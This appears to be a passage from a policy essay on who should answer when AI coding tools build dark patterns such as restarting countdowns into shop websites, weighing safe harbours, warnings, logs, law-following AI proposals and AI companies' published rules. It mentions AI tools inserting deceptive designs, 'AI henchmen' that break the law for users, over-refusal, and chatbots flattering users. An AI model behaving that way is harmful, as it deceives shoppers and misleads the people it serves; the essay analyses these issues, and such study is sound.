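A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it meets certain conditions. For example, Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, provides a defence for companies that discover their own violations through testing. This gives companies less reason to avoid finding out about violations. But the defence applies only to violations of that law, which does not ban ordinary commercial dark patterns.

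A similar safe harbour could strengthen the incentive to fix coding tools. In the invented example, with a 5% chance of a sanction, the fix saves the provider €200,000 in expected sanctions. If the fix gave the provider complete protection, it would remove all €300,000 of expected sanctions and the provider would break even. But 1,000 unlawful sites would remain, and their customers could then claim only from the shops.

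A better compromise would protect the provider from penalties but keep refunds available. The provider should have to repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the system prompt. Otherwise, it could pass once and stay protected while running a completely different tool. It should also lose protection if it ignores a specific complaint.

#### Telling the shop

A duty to warn would be easy to meet and would leave owners free to decide. A specific warning, such as "This countdown restarts on every visit," is useful because an owner can check the countdown and correct it. Owners have already learned to ignore general warnings such as "Make sure your site complies with applicable law."

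Warnings can also shift responsibility without improving the page. If the tool adds a fake countdown and then warns the owner about it, the provider has done more work for a worse result than if the tool had left the countdown out. Some customers might prefer a tool that never warns, because a recorded warning is evidence against them. Warnings work better in doubtful cases, such as the preselected annual plan.

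Specific legal warnings could conflict with the model developer's own rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* classes advising an individual on their legal obligations as a high-risk use and requires a qualified person to review the recommendation before it is delivered. A builder running on Anthropic's model could probably report that a countdown restarts without this review. The requirement might apply if the builder told the owners that their page breached German law, and few companies that offer builders could afford a lawyer for every page.

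#### Recording who added what

Logs would make it easier to divide liability according to each party's control. A useful log would record the shop owner's request, the version of the model and system prompt, the code produced, any warning and the owner's later edits. The tool provider already handles most of this information, so it could keep the log more cheaply than the shop owner could.

*Breaking the extractive digital business model* (Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat, 2026), a position paper for the digital rights network EDRi, proposes that digital services keep design logs, run fairness tests and assess how their designs affect behaviour. It also proposes holding suppliers of interface templates accountable and presuming that a design is illegal if it reproduces a prohibited pattern across several services.

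That presumption would suit a coding tool that put the same countdown on thousands of sites. It would be harder to apply to a model that writes slightly different code each time, although the paper proposes that regulators judge a design by its logic and effect, not its exact appearance. Keeping all the records and assessments would be a heavy burden for a two-person shop. A lighter rule could require the provider to keep the log and give the shop a copy on request.

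### Designing the tool to follow the law

Lawmakers could also require coding tools to avoid unlawful designs. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should design AI agents to refuse illegal acts, even when users order or reward those acts. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users but break the law whenever that seems worthwhile. A law-following coding tool asked for a page "optimised for conversion" would write persuasive text but would not add a false deadline.

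O'Keefe and colleagues expect liability after the fact to fall short because violations can be hard to detect, causation can be hard to prove, and companies can arrange to have little to lose. They favour checks before deployment in high-stakes settings, especially government. They are unsure when the law should require law-following AI elsewhere, and they prioritise central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law over niche rules. A rule on how many clicks it takes to cancel a subscription looks niche, but lying to customers about an offer is closer to ordinary fraud.

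Several of O'Keefe and colleagues' milder proposals would suit coding tools better than a licensing system. Developers could owe a duty of reasonable care to make their agents follow the law, or have to disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that negligence law might cover pure economic loss when an AI agent causes it by acting unlawfully. That would remove one of the main obstacles to the shop's customers suing the provider.

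#### Whose law would the tool break?

The proposal has a basic legal difficulty. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) explains that the law imposes duties on persons, so an AI system, like a cow, has no legal duties to follow. O'Keefe and colleagues would solve this by giving AI agents legal duties but no rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique by Katalina Hernandez Delgado, notes that their argument builds on agency law, which assumes that a human agent has an independent obligation to obey the law. An app builder's software lacks the obligation that a web designer working for the shop has.

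A simpler rule could have coding tools check whether the shop would break the law by publishing the page. Nobody would then need to decide whether software can commit an unfair commercial practice.

Many laws also depend on intent, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that such concepts do not apply straightforwardly to AI systems. This matters less for dark patterns, because the main EU and US rules can apply without intent. The paper also raises a concern more relevant to dark patterns, that conduct that is harmless when one person does it may be harmful when AI systems do it everywhere. For example, a preselected annual plan might be lawful in every shop that uses it and still cost consumers a great deal if it became the default across the web. A tool that only followed the law would not prevent this.

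#### How strictly should it comply?

Lawfare's report compares law-following AI to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even for laws they support, such as traffic rules. Rules that authorities rarely enforce could suddenly affect everybody, perhaps more severely than lawmakers intended. Society seems to have little to lose if every restarting countdown timer disappeared, but the objection is stronger for vague rules, such as the EU's ban on "disproportionate" barriers to cancelling, because one toolmaker's interpretation would in effect bind thousands of shops that had no chance to dispute it.

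That company would also have to choose between reading a law literally and reading it by its purpose, and between interpretations that favour consumers and ones that favour businesses. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an AI agent might predict how a court would decide, and might sometimes take an action that could turn out to be illegal. With this approach, a coding tool could leave out the false countdown, build the preselected plan if the price is clear, and tell the owners that the plan carries some risk.

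Over-refusal is easier to avoid here than in a conversation about a topic like dangerous chemicals, because the tool rarely has to reject the whole request. It can build an honest page and omit the unlawful part. It will still make mistakes when it lacks relevant information. For example, it cannot determine whether the page needs Germany's cancellation button if it has no information about which countries the shop sells to.

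### The rules that AI companies already publish

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits using the company's products to violate applicable law. It also bans developing or supporting a product that uses "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making", and it prohibits fake reviews as a deceptive activity. These rules would cover much of what dark patterns do to shoppers, but shoppers have no contract with Anthropic.

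The policy governs people and businesses that use Anthropic's products, including tool providers and their customers. Anthropic can warn them, limit their access or suspend it, and its real-time safeguards may block some outputs. But a rule against using Claude for deception gives little guidance to owners who asked only for more sales and do not know that their countdown is false. No one can tell from the policy alone how the model will respond to a request like theirs.

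OpenAI's Model Spec is a closer match because it describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version in 2024, included a rule that the model should not "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". OpenAI acknowledged that legality can depend on where the developer and user are. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the February 2025 version banned producing illegal content and directly taking illegal actions.

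A false countdown doesn't fit that wording well, because the code is not illegal to possess and the violation normally occurs when the shop shows the countdown to consumers. The 2024 wording fits better because it bans facilitating illegal activity.

The February 2025 version of the Model Spec also ranks instructions, with OpenAI's rules first, then those of the developer that builds on the model, then the user's. A tool provider's sales target therefore outranks a shop owner's request for a plain page, but it should not override OpenAI's rule about illegal activity. The shopper gives no instructions, so the ranking does not include them.

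OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists preventing serious harm to "users or others" among the company's goals, and "others" could include shoppers. But OpenAI says that these goals are not direct instructions to the model, and that it does not want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. A shopper's protection therefore depends on the specific rules and on whether the model applies them when nobody has mentioned deception.

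Only tests of generated pages can show whether the model produces dark patterns. Existing tests of dark patterns in AI often don't examine such pages. *DarkBench* (2025), by Esben Kran and colleagues, examines how chatbots treat their users, including whether they flatter them or favour the developer's own products. A model could do well on that test and still write a countdown that restarts whenever a shopper reloads the page.
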